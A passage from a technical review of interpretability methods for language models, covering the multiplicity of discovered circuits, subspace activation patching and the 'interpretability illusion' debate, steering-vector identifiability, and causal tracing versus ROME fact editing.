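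In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale kept the model (GPT-2 small) and the task (indirect objects) fixed and varied seven aspects of the analysis: the search objective, the ablation method, the corrupted prompts, the evaluation metric, the size threshold, the prompt wording and the random seed. Every option came from a published implementation. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the threshold.

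A fixed rule then turned each circuit into a short statement of where the behaviour is located and how many components it involves. Two randomly chosen analyses led to different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement, from 41% of the analyses, was that the behaviour is spread over many components, mainly in early layers. The second most common, from 28%, was that it involves few components, mainly in late layers.

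Standardising any single choice would leave much of the disagreement in place. If everyone used the same evaluation metric, statements would still differ 59% of the time, and fixing any other single choice reduced the rate of disagreement by about 3 percentage points or less. The random seed, which determined the sample of prompts, made almost no difference at this level of detail.

Circuit size made the biggest difference. The circuits had between 10 and 10,000 of the model's 32,491 edges. Among circuits of the same size, the statements differed 27% of the time, compared with 42% for random circuits of matching sizes. The searches therefore do find something about the model, but a researcher using other reasonable settings might well contradict the location given by any single circuit.

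Differences in circuit size also explain much of Mahale's median Jaccard index of 0.04. A circuit of 10 edges and one of 10,000 can't have an index above 0.001, even if the larger contains the smaller. Based on the number of circuits Mahale reports at each size, about 47% of pairs differ in size by a factor of 25 or more, so their index could not have exceeded 0.04 whatever edges the searches chose. The median is therefore weak evidence that the circuits are very different, although they may well be.

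### Are the circuits interchangeable?

In a direct reply to Bayat Makou and colleagues, Mahale concludes that the circuits found by the searches are not interchangeable. Equivalent circuits should get the same prompts right, but these agreed on only 60% of prompts. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what the circuits' accuracies would produce if their errors were unrelated, was 0.015, where 1 is perfect agreement.

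The two studies compared very different collections of circuits:

| | *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (four larger models) | *Explanation Multiplicity* |
|---|---|---|
| What varied | Word frequency and prompts | Seven analysis choices |
| Task | Copying a word | Indirect objects |
| Circuit size (share of all edges) | 2.8–12.3%, averaged by model | 0.03–31% |
| Accuracy of circuits alone | 88–96%, averaged by model | 51–95%, depending on size |
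| Pairs agreeing on a prompt | 78–93% | 52–92%, depending on size |

A third of Mahale's circuits had 10 edges, and the lowest accuracy was 51%, about chance for a choice between two names. Circuits that can't do the task are not competing explanations of how the model does it. Many probably survived because of the metric. Just over half of the surviving analyses used comprehensiveness, which scores the damage from removing a circuit. Ten edges can easily be necessary for a task without being sufficient, and this metric rejected only 13 of 3,960 analyses, compared with 78% for the metric that scores what a circuit can do alone.

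Bayat Makou and colleagues saw an effect similar to the one in Mahale's study when they changed their search method. EAP-IG, which ranks edges by gradients and resembles the methods in that study, produced circuits with 2% accuracy in the largest Pythia model, while ACDC circuits of the same size reached 88%. Even with five times as many edges, the EAP-IG circuits reached only 60%.

Low accuracy can't be the whole explanation, because kappa stayed between 0.016 and 0.047 at every circuit size, including sizes where the circuits were 95% accurate. The Pythia circuits may also share few mistakes. Two circuits that are each right 88% of the time and make unrelated errors agree on 0.88² + 0.12² = 79% of prompts. At 96% accuracy, they agree on 92%. The agreement that Bayat Makou and colleagues observed spanned almost exactly this range.

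Whether circuits are interchangeable therefore depends partly on what they are used for. The Pythia circuits are interchangeable if the aim is to reproduce the model's average accuracy on the task. Neither study gives much reason to think that one circuit could replace another as an explanation of why the model got a particular prompt wrong. Testing this would require comparing the circuits with the model's errors as well as with each other.

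### Circuits as estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes treating any such explanation as a statistical estimate. An explanation e predicts the network's answers to a set of questions, such as what it will output after a given ablation. Its risk is its average error:

L(e) = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q),

where D measures how far apart two answers are. For circuits, the questions usually concern what happens when everything else is ablated. A search estimates which circuit has the lowest risk from a finite number of prompts.

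With few prompts, the search may pick a circuit whose true risk is not the lowest. More prompts reduce this error, but they can't break a tie between circuits that share the lowest risk. In that case, the paper recommends reporting all the tied circuits.

It also recommends running the same search on networks with random weights, since exhaustive searches have found explanations even in those. With B random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), so getting below 0.05 requires only 20.

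Méloux, Portet and Peyrard applied the statistical view to circuit discovery. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, that work found that gradient-based scores for edges vary widely from input to input. To address this, Bayat Makou and colleagues repeat the search and keep the edges that most runs select, which raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points in the Pythia models.

A majority vote favours stable edges, but it doesn't explain why the others are unstable. An edge that appears in only one search out of three may be noise, or it may be a working substitute for a second edge that the other two searches kept. To find out, one would have to remove the second edge and see whether the first starts to matter, as Gong and colleagues did with the backup heads.

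## Patching part of an activation

Circuits consist of whole neurons, heads or MLPs, and each of these can carry several kinds of information at once. To isolate one concept, researchers often patch only the part of an activation that lies along a direction d. If h is the activation on the base input and h′ the activation on the source input, the patched activation is

h + (d·h′ − d·h)d.

This sets the reading along d to its source value and leaves the readings along all directions perpendicular to d unchanged. Suppose d = (0.6, 0.8), h = (5, 10) and h′ = (10, 10). The reading along d is 11 for h and 14 for h′, so the patch adds 3 × (0.6, 0.8) to h. The result is (6.8, 12.4), whose reading along d is 14. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) points out that patching a single neuron is the special case in which d runs along that neuron's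 axis. To patch a larger subspace, one applies the formula to several directions perpendicular to each other.

### Learning the direction

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns the direction by gradient descent:

1. Start with a random direction or subspace.
2. Patch along it for many pairs of inputs.
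3. Compare the network's outputs with the outputs that a hypothesised algorithm predicts.
4. Adjust the direction slightly to reduce the mismatch, and repeat.

The network's own weights stay frozen throughout.

The paper illustrates this with a small network for AND. The network rotates its two inputs by 20 degrees, adds the two resulting units, and outputs "true" if the sum exceeds 1.8. The input (0, 1) gives the units −0.34 and 0.94, and (1, 1) gives 0.60 and 1.28. Copying the first unit from the (1, 1) run into the (0, 1) run makes the sum 1.54, so the network outputs "false", but the algorithm predicts "true" because both its inputs are now true. Patching along the direction (0.94, 0.34) instead undoes the rotation and gives 0.60 and 1.28. Their sum is 1.88, so the network's output matches the algorithm's.

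In a larger test, a network had to decide whether two pairs of objects had the same relation, equal or unequal. DAS found subspaces for the two intermediate comparisons, one within each pair, with an IIA of 100%, while the best groups of neurons from a brute-force search reached 60%.

A perfect score can still leave open what the subspace represents. The paper also trained BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by one word, such as "taxi" in place of "car". DAS found a subspace with an IIA of 100% for whether one word entails the other. But a second search split that subspace almost perfectly into a part for each word's identity, so the subspace may store the identities of the two words rather than the relation between them.

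Researchers still use the one-dimensional version of DAS. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026), for example, trains a direction on some grammatical constructions and tests it on a held-out construction. This guards against a direction that works only on its training examples, but it doesn't help distinguish between directions that work equally well on all examples, since the objective depends only on the outputs.

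### Three units and a curve of solutions

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives a minimal example of this. Its network takes a number x, computes three hidden units h = x(1, 0, 1), and outputs (0, 2, 1)·h, which is 0·x + 2·0 + 1·x = x.

If the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, the base activation is (1, 0, 1). Patching along unit 3 gives (1, 0, 5), and the network outputs 5. Along (1, 1, 0)/√2, the base reading is 1/√2 and the source reading is 5/√2, so patching in this direction adds (4/√2) × (1, 1, 0)/√2 = (2, 2, 0). The base activation becomes (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5. Both patches produce exactly the source's output, although the two directions have no unit in common.

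We can work out the effect of any direction. Write w₁ = (1, 0, 1) for the change in h when the input grows by 1, and w₂ = (0, 2, 1) for the readout weights. A patch along a unit-length direction d moves h by (d·w₁)d, so per unit change of input it moves the output by

e(d) = (d·w₁)(d·w₂).

The first factor measures how much the activation varies along d, and the second measures how strongly the output responds to d. An effect of 1 means the patch reproduces the source's answer.

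| Direction d | d·w₁ | d·w₂ | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Unit 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Unit 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | 0.71 | 1.41 | 1 |
| (1, 0, 1)/√2, along which h varies | 1.41 | 0.71 | 1 |
| (0, 2, 1)/√5, to which the output responds | 0.45 | 2.24 | 1 |
| (0.44, 0.55, 0.71) | 1.15 | 1.81 | 2.08 |

These are only some of the solutions. The effect equals dᵀMd, where M is the symmetric matrix ½(w₁w₂ᵀ + w₂w₁ᵀ). Its eigenvalues are (1 + √10)/2 ≈ 2.08, 0 and (1 − √10)/2 ≈ −1.08. If p, q and r are the coordinates of d along the three eigenvectors, then

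e(d) = 2.08p² − 1.08r², with p² + q² + r² = 1.

Setting the effect to 1 gives p² = (1 + 1.08r²)/2.08, so p is never 0. Substituting this into the second equation gives q² + 1.52r² = 0.52, an ellipse. Each point on the ellipse gives one solution with positive p and one with negative p, so the solutions form two closed loops on opposite sides of the sphere. Since d and −d produce the same patch, the two loops represent one closed curve of directions, each with an effect of exactly 1.

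The largest possible effect is 2.08, for the direction halfway between w₁ and w₂. In the example, patching this direction changes the output from 1 to 1 + 4 × 2.08 ≈ 9.3, well past the source's output of 5. Copying the whole activation gives (5, 0, 5) and an output of 5, which is an effect of 1, so patching part of an activation can have more than twice the effect of patching all of it.

### Null-space and dormant directions

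The success of patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 is odd because patching unit 1 or unit 2 alone has no effect. Unit 1 varies with the input but lies in the readout's null space, so changing it doesn't affect the output. Changing unit 2 would affect the output, but unit 2 is dormant, meaning it is 0 for every input. A patch along the combined direction moves both units by the same amount, which depends on the difference in unit 1, and the change in unit 2 alters the output. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion because the patch creates a pathway that the network does not normally use.

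Patching unit 3 gives (1, 0, 5). The network never produces this activation or (3, 2, 1), and (1, 0, 5) is farther from the line of activations that do occur (2.83 against 2.45). Unit 3 therefore can't be defended on the grounds that its patch leaves the activation in a more normal state.

The labels "null-space" and "dormant" do not settle the matter either, because they depend on how we divide up the space. Consider these three axes at right angles:

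- (1, 1, 0)/√2, which now carries the entire signal from input to output.
- (−1, 1, −2)/√6, which the readout ignores.
- (−1, 1, 1)/√3, along which the activation is always 0.

Unit 3 is at right angles to the first axis, so it is a mixture of the other two axes, one null-space and one dormant. Makelov and colleagues point out this reversal and call the distinction artificial in this network, but they argue that it is not artificial in a transformer, where a similar change of axes would have to mix an MLP's neurons with the residual stream. Those components do different jobs, so an explanation that mixed them would be less natural. This argument relies on a judgement about which explanations are simpler, which patching results alone do not provide.

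### An MLP that seems to hold a name's position

A transformer has room for many such directions. In GPT-2 small, each MLP has 3,072 neurons and writes to a residual stream with 768 coordinates, so the null space of its output weights has at least 2,304 dimensions. If the residual stream contains a concept that the MLP reads, the neurons' activations vary with the concept, partly within that null space. Some combination of neurons can also write almost any vector to the stream, including the one that later components read as the concept. Adding the null-space direction that varies with the concept to the direction that writes this vector gives a direction that seems to hold the concept. Makelov and colleagues therefore expect such a direction in every MLP between a component that writes a concept and one that reads it.

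Makelov and colleagues tested this on the indirect object task. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 output a signal for whether the repeated name came first or second in the sentence, and the name movers in later layers read that signal. Wang and colleagues had found no significant role for the MLP in layer 8. Makelov and colleagues ran DAS on that MLP's neurons and, for comparison, on the residual stream after layer 8.

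They patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the two names, which should make the model switch to the wrong name. They measured how much of the logit difference between the names each patch removed. At 100%, the two names have equal logits on average, and above 100%, the model tends to prefer the wrong name.

| What they patched | Logit difference removed | Answers switched |
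|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its row-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its null-space part | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |

The row-space part is what remains of the direction without its null-space part. It contains everything the writing step can pass on, yet patching it alone had less than a third of the full direction's effect. Patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened the right answer. Most of the learned direction's effect therefore came from variation in the null space activating a nearly dormant direction, as in the three-unit network.

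The test sentences used new names, objects, places and wording, so the direction did not merely fit its training sentences. Using only one dimension does not explain the result either. A learned subspace of 100 dimensions removed 62% of the logit difference, but only 17% when Makelov and colleagues enlarged it so that the null-space and row-space parts could vary separately. Similarly, patching units 1 and 2 together in the three-unit network has no effect, although the plane they span contains (1, 1, 0)/√2.

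Makelov and colleagues also trained a direction on an MLP with random weights and added the change it produced to the real MLP's output. This removed even more of the logit difference than the original direction had, which suggests that a useful-looking direction can exist because of an MLP's place in the network, whatever the MLP has learned. *Finding Alignments* had reported a related result for whole random networks. DAS could not raise the IIA when the hidden layer was small, but it could when the layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input.

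### A direction that passed more checks

Makelov and colleagues regard the learned residual-stream direction as a genuine success, and they tested it in several ways besides measuring its effect on the output.

The three main name movers read a 192-dimensional subspace of the residual stream. Keeping only the part of the learned direction in that subspace still removed 127.5% of the logit difference, so the effect did not depend on a part that these heads ignore. The learned direction had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that the name movers' attention is most sensitive to, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. Of the earlier heads and MLPs, only the heads already known to write the position signal wrote different amounts along the learned direction for the two name orders.

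The network's structure is also a reason to trust it, because no signal at the last token can bypass a patch to the residual stream, while the position signal can easily bypass the MLP. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend searching for directions in the residual stream and checking more than their effect on the output.

*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) follows the first recommendation and also chooses subspaces that share as little information as possible, rather than those with the largest patching effects. In the three-unit network, this criterion would exclude (1, 1, 0)/√2, but it would also exclude unit 3, because units 1 and 3 always hold the same number.

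These checks are good evidence that the position signal is in the residual stream at that point, but they do not identify a single direction for it. The direction the name movers are most sensitive to removed 111.5% of the logit difference on its own, and it is about 39 degrees from the learned direction (cosine 0.78).

### Is it an illusion?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) defend DAS, which several of them had developed. They accept that such directions are common but reject the word "illusion".

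Wu and colleagues first argue that the row-space test also rejects unit 3, the direction that Makelov and colleagues treat as genuine. The row-space part of unit 3 is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Putting this into the patching formula gives an effect of 0.2, so unit 3 appears to owe 80% of its effect to the null space. However, this vector is shorter than 1, and Makelov and colleagues' code rescales such parts to length 1. Rescaling removes the loss, because (0, 2, 1)/√5 has an effect of exactly 1. Wu and colleagues mistakenly say in a footnote that rescaling would make the loss even larger.

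The test still fails to single out unit 3 in the three-unit network, with or without rescaling. The row space there is a single line, so after rescaling every direction has the same row-space part, and (1, 1, 0)/√2 passes too. Without rescaling, that direction keeps an effect of 0.4, twice as much as unit 3. Wu and colleagues are therefore right about this network, even though their footnote is wrong.

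The objection is weaker for GPT-2, where the row space has 768 dimensions and the learned direction lost most of its effect despite the rescaling. Wu and colleagues make the fair general point that a genuine direction can overlap with the null space, because nothing forces a network's normal variation to avoid it, so a drop in the row-space test does not prove an illusion. The −8% for the whole MLP is better evidence because it does not depend on dividing up the direction.

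They next argue that a network can have several valid descriptions. The three-unit network's contributions to the output are x, −x and x along the perpendicular directions (1, 1, 0)/√2, (1, −1, 0)/√2 and unit 3. One can say that the network copies x once, or that it copies x twice and subtracts one copy. Both descriptions are correct, and the patches give no basis for choosing between them.

By analogy, the MLP in GPT-2 might contain two position signals that cancel out. Makelov and colleagues find this unlikely, since their argument implies that practically every MLP between a writer and a reader would contain such a pair. The random-weights experiment supports them. One can still describe a random MLP as containing cancelling signals, but this doesn't show what training put there. Wu and colleagues would regard well-supported cases as evidence of "latent causal structure", which is reasonable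 if the question is what an intervention could make the network do, but doesn't establish where the network gets the position signal in normal operation.

Their last major objection is that the effect is too small. The learned MLP direction switched only 4.2% of answers, while GPT-2 solves about 92% of the examples, so Wu and colleagues consider the search a failure. Their own run gave an IIA of 4% for the MLP and 70% for the residual stream. They also criticise the logit measure, because a patch that lowers the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes about half of the logit difference without changing any answer.

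That criticism is correct in principle, but the gap in GPT-2 averaged about 3.3 logits, which is not tiny. It corresponds to odds of 27 to 1, and removing 46.7% of it would reduce the odds to roughly 6 to 1. Several components contribute to this task in GPT-2, so a single one can have a real effect without changing many answers. Wu and colleagues' own results fit this explanation, since no single attention head in layer 8 had an IIA above 0% for the position signal, and the two most important heads together stayed below 20%.

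Still, anyone who required a high IIA would have rejected the MLP direction without further tests. The GPT-2 experiment shows that a patch can have a sizeable effect for the wrong reason, but not that a wrong location can easily achieve high accuracy on new examples. Makelov and colleagues also found directions that often switched a model's answers to factual questions, but they trained each one on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues rightly object that such a direction may only produce one particular answer.

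### When a part has more effect than the whole

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) explains how patching a learned direction can have a larger effect than patching the whole activation that contains it. Its reference is whole-state patching, which copies the entire activation at a location and involves no learning. In GPT-2's residual stream, patching the learned direction removed more of the logit difference than whole-state patching did.

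Suppose that changing the input changes the activation by Δ, and that the gradient of the output with respect to the activation is w. To first order (ignoring curvature in the output's response), whole-state patching changes the output by w·Δ, while patching only along a unit direction d changes it by (w·d)(d·Δ). The separate effects of patching along each of a full set of perpendicular directions add up to w·Δ, because a dot product is the sum of the products of the coordinates along any such set of axes.

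Patching part of an activation can therefore have a larger effect than patching all of it only if patching the rest moves the output in the opposite direction. The three-unit network is linear, so the effects of the parts add up exactly to the effect of the whole. The best direction has an effect of 2.08 and the other two eigenvectors have effects of 0 and −1.08, for a total of 1. The larger effect doesn't mean that the best direction isolates x more cleanly.

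The possible excess depends on the angle θ between Δ and w. If all pairs of inputs share the same w, the direction with the largest effect lies halfway between Δ and w, and patching along it has ½(1 + 1/cos θ) times the effect of patching the whole activation. In the three-unit network, θ is about 72 degrees, which gives 2.08 again.

DAS normally trains with cross-entropy, which keeps rewarding a higher probability for the source's answer even after the patch matches the network's behaviour on the source input. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested whether this objective causes the excess. They patched at the readout, the last activation before the output, where patching the whole state has exactly the same effect as replacing the input. Their 14 models ranged from 124 million to 32 billion parameters.

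With cross-entropy, DAS had a larger effect than whole-state patching in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task, and its median effect per model was 1.64 to 3.00 times as large. When only the objective was changed, to penalise the squared distance from the effect of replacing the input, DAS started from the same random directions and ended up a median of 3.0% away from that effect.

A direction trained towards a target is expected to get close to it, but the same activations of the same network allow both results, so the size of a learned effect depends heavily on the target the researcher chose. In tasks with only two possible answers, the median angle was 79.7 degrees, at which the formula allows an effect 3.3 times that of patching the whole activation.

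The excess could arise because the whole activation also carries unrelated changes that work against the concept, and DAS filters them out. In some of the original tasks on subject–verb agreement, the two sentences had different nouns as well as a different number. Tanyel and Ayvaz rebuilt these pairs so that only singular and plural differed. The median effect of DAS per model was still 1.20 to 2.14 times the full effect, almost the same as before, so the different nouns probably don't explain the excess. The rebuilt pairs can't separate grammatical number from other features of the plural form.

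They compared DAS with whole-state patching at 18,221 locations in six small models, where a location is one part of the sentence at one layer. DAS trained with cross-entropy had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of them. Training DAS to match the whole-state effect at each location removed most of the excess, but training it to match the full effect of changing the input did not, because a single location usually produces only part of that effect.

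Much of the excess inside the network depends on attention. When Tanyel and Ayvaz held the later attention weights at their values from the base run, 58% of the total excess disappeared, while patching the whole activation kept 90% of its total effect. A learned direction can make later heads attend more to the patched location even when patching the whole activation does not. The simple geometry predicts these cases less well than cases at the readout.

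A higher score on a benchmark that ranks methods by how strongly their patches change the output is therefore not, by itself, evidence of more accurate localisation. CausalGym, a benchmark of 29 grammatical tasks, ranks methods this way, and the median DAS score is two to three times that of whole-state patching. When Tanyel and Ayvaz recreated the comparison, almost all of the gap came from DAS patches changing the output more than whole-state patches did at the same places.

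### A check against whole-state patching

Tanyel and Ayvaz propose that researchers compare every learned effect with a reference from the same location:

1. Measure the effect of patching the whole state there, either alone or as an addition to a patch on one other part of the sentence, whichever is larger.
2. Report the ratio of the learned effect to this reference, and do not treat any excess as stronger evidence about the location.
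3. If the reference is not above zero but the learned effect is, do not conclude that the network uses the location.

They also recommend repeating the learned patch with attention held fixed. The check needs at most five patched runs per test pair and works for directions found by any method.

The main example is a film review, "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it", in a version of Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters. At "sweet" in layer 8, patching the learned direction produced 0.53 of the full effect of changing the review's sentiment, and patching the whole state produced 0.54. At "cherished" in layer 10, the learned direction produced 0.86 and the whole state only 0.10. Holding the attention fixed removed 89% of the learned direction's effect at "cherished". DAS alone would make "cherished" look like the more important location.

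At 4,300 of the 18,221 locations, DAS changed the output even though patching the whole state had no significant positive effect. Most of these changes were small (the median was 0.04 of the full effect), so counting only large effects would exclude many of the false locations, but not all.

The MLP direction in GPT-2 fails the check because patching the whole MLP had an effect of −8%. The residual-stream direction passes, with a ratio of 1.14. Both verdicts are sensible, but whole-state patching measures only a location's net effect. If two parts of an activation carry a concept but their effects cancel out, the measured effect is zero. Tanyel and Ayvaz reply that the rest of the network receives only the net effect. This is a good answer if we want to know what a location contributes to the output, but it does not show that the concept is absent there.

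Patching one location at a time can also miss effects that need changes in several places. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) calculates how much such tests miss when the output could be any cubic function of several sites and the connections are affine (linear plus a constant). They miss 30.0% of the dimensions of this class with two sites and 71.4% with five, which equal the shares of a cubic polynomial's terms that combine at least two variables (3 of 10 and 40 of 56). Tanyel and Ayvaz's reference includes at most one other part of the sentence, so it would miss an effect that required three parts.

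In the three-unit network, the check would flag the direction with an effect of 2.08. But every direction on the closed curve has the same effect as the whole state, so unit 3 and (1, 1, 0)/√2 both pass with a ratio of 1. Choosing between them requires a criterion other than the size of the effect.

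## Steering and editing: success at many places

Steering adds a vector to an activation while a model runs, and editing permanently changes some of the model's weights. Both change the model's behaviour without copying activations from another input. Researchers use them to control models, and often treat success as evidence that they have found where a concept or fact is located.

### Adding a vector

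To steer a model towards politeness, a researcher replaces the activation h at some layer with h + αv. The number α sets the strength, and v is usually the difference between the mean activations on polite and rude prompts.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that a model's behaviour cannot determine the steering vector v. Their argument uses the Jacobian J, a matrix that gives how much each output changes per small change in each coordinate of the activation. To first order, adding αv to the activation changes the outputs by αJv. If a vector u is in the null space of J, then Ju = 0 and J(v + u) = Jv, so v + u has the same first-order effect as v. For example, if the outputs depend only on the first two of three units, the vectors (1, 2, 0) and (1, 2, 50) have the same effect, even though they are 87 degrees apart.

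Venkatesh and Kurapath tested this on Qwen2.5 (3 billion parameters) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). They steered for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness, first with v and then with v plus a random perpendicular vector, and scored the resulting text for the trait. They then calculated the effect size, which is the difference between the two average scores divided by the scores' standard deviation. It averaged 0.119 and 0.131 in the two models, and researchers conventionally call anything below 0.2 negligible. They also compared vectors from two extraction methods, which had similar measured effects even though the cosines between them ranged from −0.54 to +0.32.

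### Does the model ignore the added vectors?

These results don't show that the added vectors were in the null space. The altered vector was v + u, and in the main test u had a length of 1 while v kept its original length. If v has a length of 10, adding u turns it by less than 6 degrees. We would expect such similar vectors to steer alike even if u is outside the null space.

A fairer test uses a vector u of the same length as v. In an appendix, perpendicular vectors of that length moved the logits 54% to 105% as far as v did, whereas a vector in the null space would not have moved them.

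Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate that the null space takes up 86–94% of activation space, but they base this on how the activations vary rather than on J. A direction along which activations vary little may only be dormant, and the model could still respond to changes along it.

The null space can also change from prompt to prompt, while a steering vector has to work on many prompts. For example, a final RMSNorm divides out the length of the activation it receives. If that activation is (3, 4) on one prompt, moving it a little further along (3, 4) has no effect. If it is (4, 3) on another prompt, the direction without effect is (4, 3), so the two prompts share no null direction.

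Venkatesh and Kurapath assume that all prompts share a large null space. If the null spaces were unrelated, 72 prompts would be enough to leave no shared direction in Llama, and 15 in Qwen, given their estimates of J's rank (57 in Llama's 4,096 dimensions and 139 in Qwen's 2,048). Makelov and colleagues searched GPT-2 small's residual stream after layer 8 for a direction that has no effect on any later component, and found none.

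Two vectors can also get similar scores because neither does much. In an earlier version of Venkatesh and Kurapath's paper, which covered three traits, steering with a random perpendicular vector *alone* produced scores 96% to 102% as high as steering with v. If v made the text more polite, a random vector should have done much worse, so the most likely explanation is that neither moved the scores far from their unsteered level. Similar scores for the two extraction methods mean little without evidence that both beat no steering. Effect sizes in another of their experiments reached about 0.7, so the equivalence isn't uniform either.

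### What one score can determine

The weaker claim that different steering vectors can have the same effect on a score still holds, and it doesn't require a null space. Suppose that adding (h₁, h₂) to the activations of two units raises a politeness score by h₁ + h₂. Then (1, 0), (0, 1) and (3, −2) all raise it by 1. The first two are perpendicular, and the last two have a cosine of −0.55, close to the lowest value Venkatesh and Kurapath found. The score depends on both units, even though changing either one alone can raise it.

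If g is the gradient of the score with respect to the activation, all vectors v with the same g·v have the same first-order effect on the score. One prompt therefore gives one equation for the thousands of unknown coordinates of v. A random vector in thousands of dimensions is nearly perpendicular to g, so adding one hardly changes the score even if it changes the text in other ways. Venkatesh and Kurapath give a similar explanation. They say random additions cause diffuse changes that don't push the trait consistently in either direction.

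This kind of non-uniqueness comes from the measurement, so better measurement reduces it. If a second output depends on h₁ − h₂, the three vectors change it by 1, −1 and 5, so measuring it distinguishes them. No measurement of the outputs can distinguish vectors that differ only within a null space common to all prompts.

### Steering without a single layer

An effective steering vector may work in many places. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) finds that adding one direction reliably changes the language in which a model answers, but the best layer varies with the model, its size, the pair of languages and which way the switch goes. In some settings, removing the direction strongly affects the output language without erasing it. The direction is therefore useful for control but is probably only part of how the model represents language.

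Successful steering is even weaker evidence of a concept's location when the vector is found by optimisation. *Harnessing the Latent Space* (2026) trained a separate vector for each of many passages, and adding a passage's vector made a large model reproduce that passage almost perfectly. This does not show that the model already had a location for each passage. The model's own structure still matters, since sequences of random words were harder to reproduce than ordinary text of similar length.

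There is better evidence for vectors computed from natural activations. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering works better when the activation differences between paired prompts point in similar directions. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) finds that it also works better when activations with and without the target trait are well separated. In synthetic data with a known true direction, good separation was correlated with recovering that direction. The paper leaves open whether the separation in real models reflects anything those models use.

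### Causal tracing and rank-one editing

The best-known attempt to confirm a location by changing it concerns facts. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, first searched for facts with causal tracing, a form of activation patching that uses three runs:

1. Run the model on "The Space Needle is in downtown" and save its activations.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the vectors for "Space Needle", so that "Seattle" becomes less likely.
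3. Repeat the noisy run while restoring one saved activation, and measure how much of the probability of "Seattle" comes back.

In GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the noise lowered the right answer's probability by an average of 18.6 percentage points over 1,000 statements. Restoring the activation at the last token of the subject's name in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. MLPs accounted for much more of the effect at that token than attention did.

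Meng and colleagues then tried to overwrite facts there with Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). ROME treats an MLP's output matrix W as a lookup table. The neurons' activation at the end of the subject's name is the key k, and the MLP's output Wk is the value. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME searches for a value v* that makes the model answer "Paris", then changes the matrix to

W′ = W + (v* − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k),

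where C records how keys typically vary. Multiplying by k gives W′k = Wk + (v* − Wk) = v*, so the subject now retrieves the new value. For any other key x, the output changes by v* − Wk times xᵀC⁻¹k / kᵀC⁻¹k, which is small if x has little in common with k. The edit is called rank-one because every change it makes to the output lies along the single direction v* − Wk.

The edits carried over to rephrased prompts and mostly left the model's answers about similar subjects unchanged. They generalised best at the last token of the subject's name and at layer 18, close to the tracing peak at layer 15. Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that middle MLP layers store facts.

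But the formula works for any W. If Wk = 0, so the MLP writes nothing for this subject, the edit still makes it write v*. A successful edit therefore can't show that the matrix held the fact beforehand. Meng and colleagues conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any given fact equally well.

### Does tracing predict where editing works?

Meng and colleagues compared averages over many facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the two methods agree on individual facts. It used 652 facts known to GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. For each fact and layer, it measured the tracing effect and the rewrite score, which is the increase in the new answer's probability as a share of the largest possible increase.

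If editing works by replacing a stored fact, it should work best on facts that tracing locates at the edited layer. The correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default for this model, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

These percentages are less dramatic than they look, because ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last. Tracing therefore had little variation to explain, and much of the 94.7% probably reflects the failure at the last layer. The high success at nearly every tested layer matters more for localisation, because it means that successful editing can't single out one layer.

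Hase and colleagues also tested three other editing methods and four other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. On average, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance in editing success, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. The link between tracing and editing success was strongest when they trained the model to give the right answer despite a noisy subject, which closely imitates tracing itself. Tracing gave almost no benefit for erasing a fact, even though knowing the fact's location ought to help most there.

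Their explanation is that layers gradually build up information in the residual stream, and an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. They conclude that finding where a model carries information during a run, as tracing does, is different from finding where an edit can change the answer. The tracing result may therefore be correct even though it is a poor guide to editing.

Tracing can also be unstable. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced a model's knowledge of the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16, 12 or 20 depending on the wording of the prompt. These are only a few examples, but such noise would weaken any correlation between tracing results and editing success, though it would not explain why editing works at so many layers.

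Newer studies give mixed results:

- **Text models that fill in masked words.** *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared average tracing effects with average editing success across layers. The correlation was 0.98 in a model called LLaDA but only 0.33 in one called Dream, where editing kept working well beyond the layers that tracing favoured. Two other localisation methods agreed with tracing in both models, so a poor tracing method doesn't explain the difference.
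- **Models that take audio.** *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) finds that layers and word positions with larger tracing effects also gave better and more specific edits.
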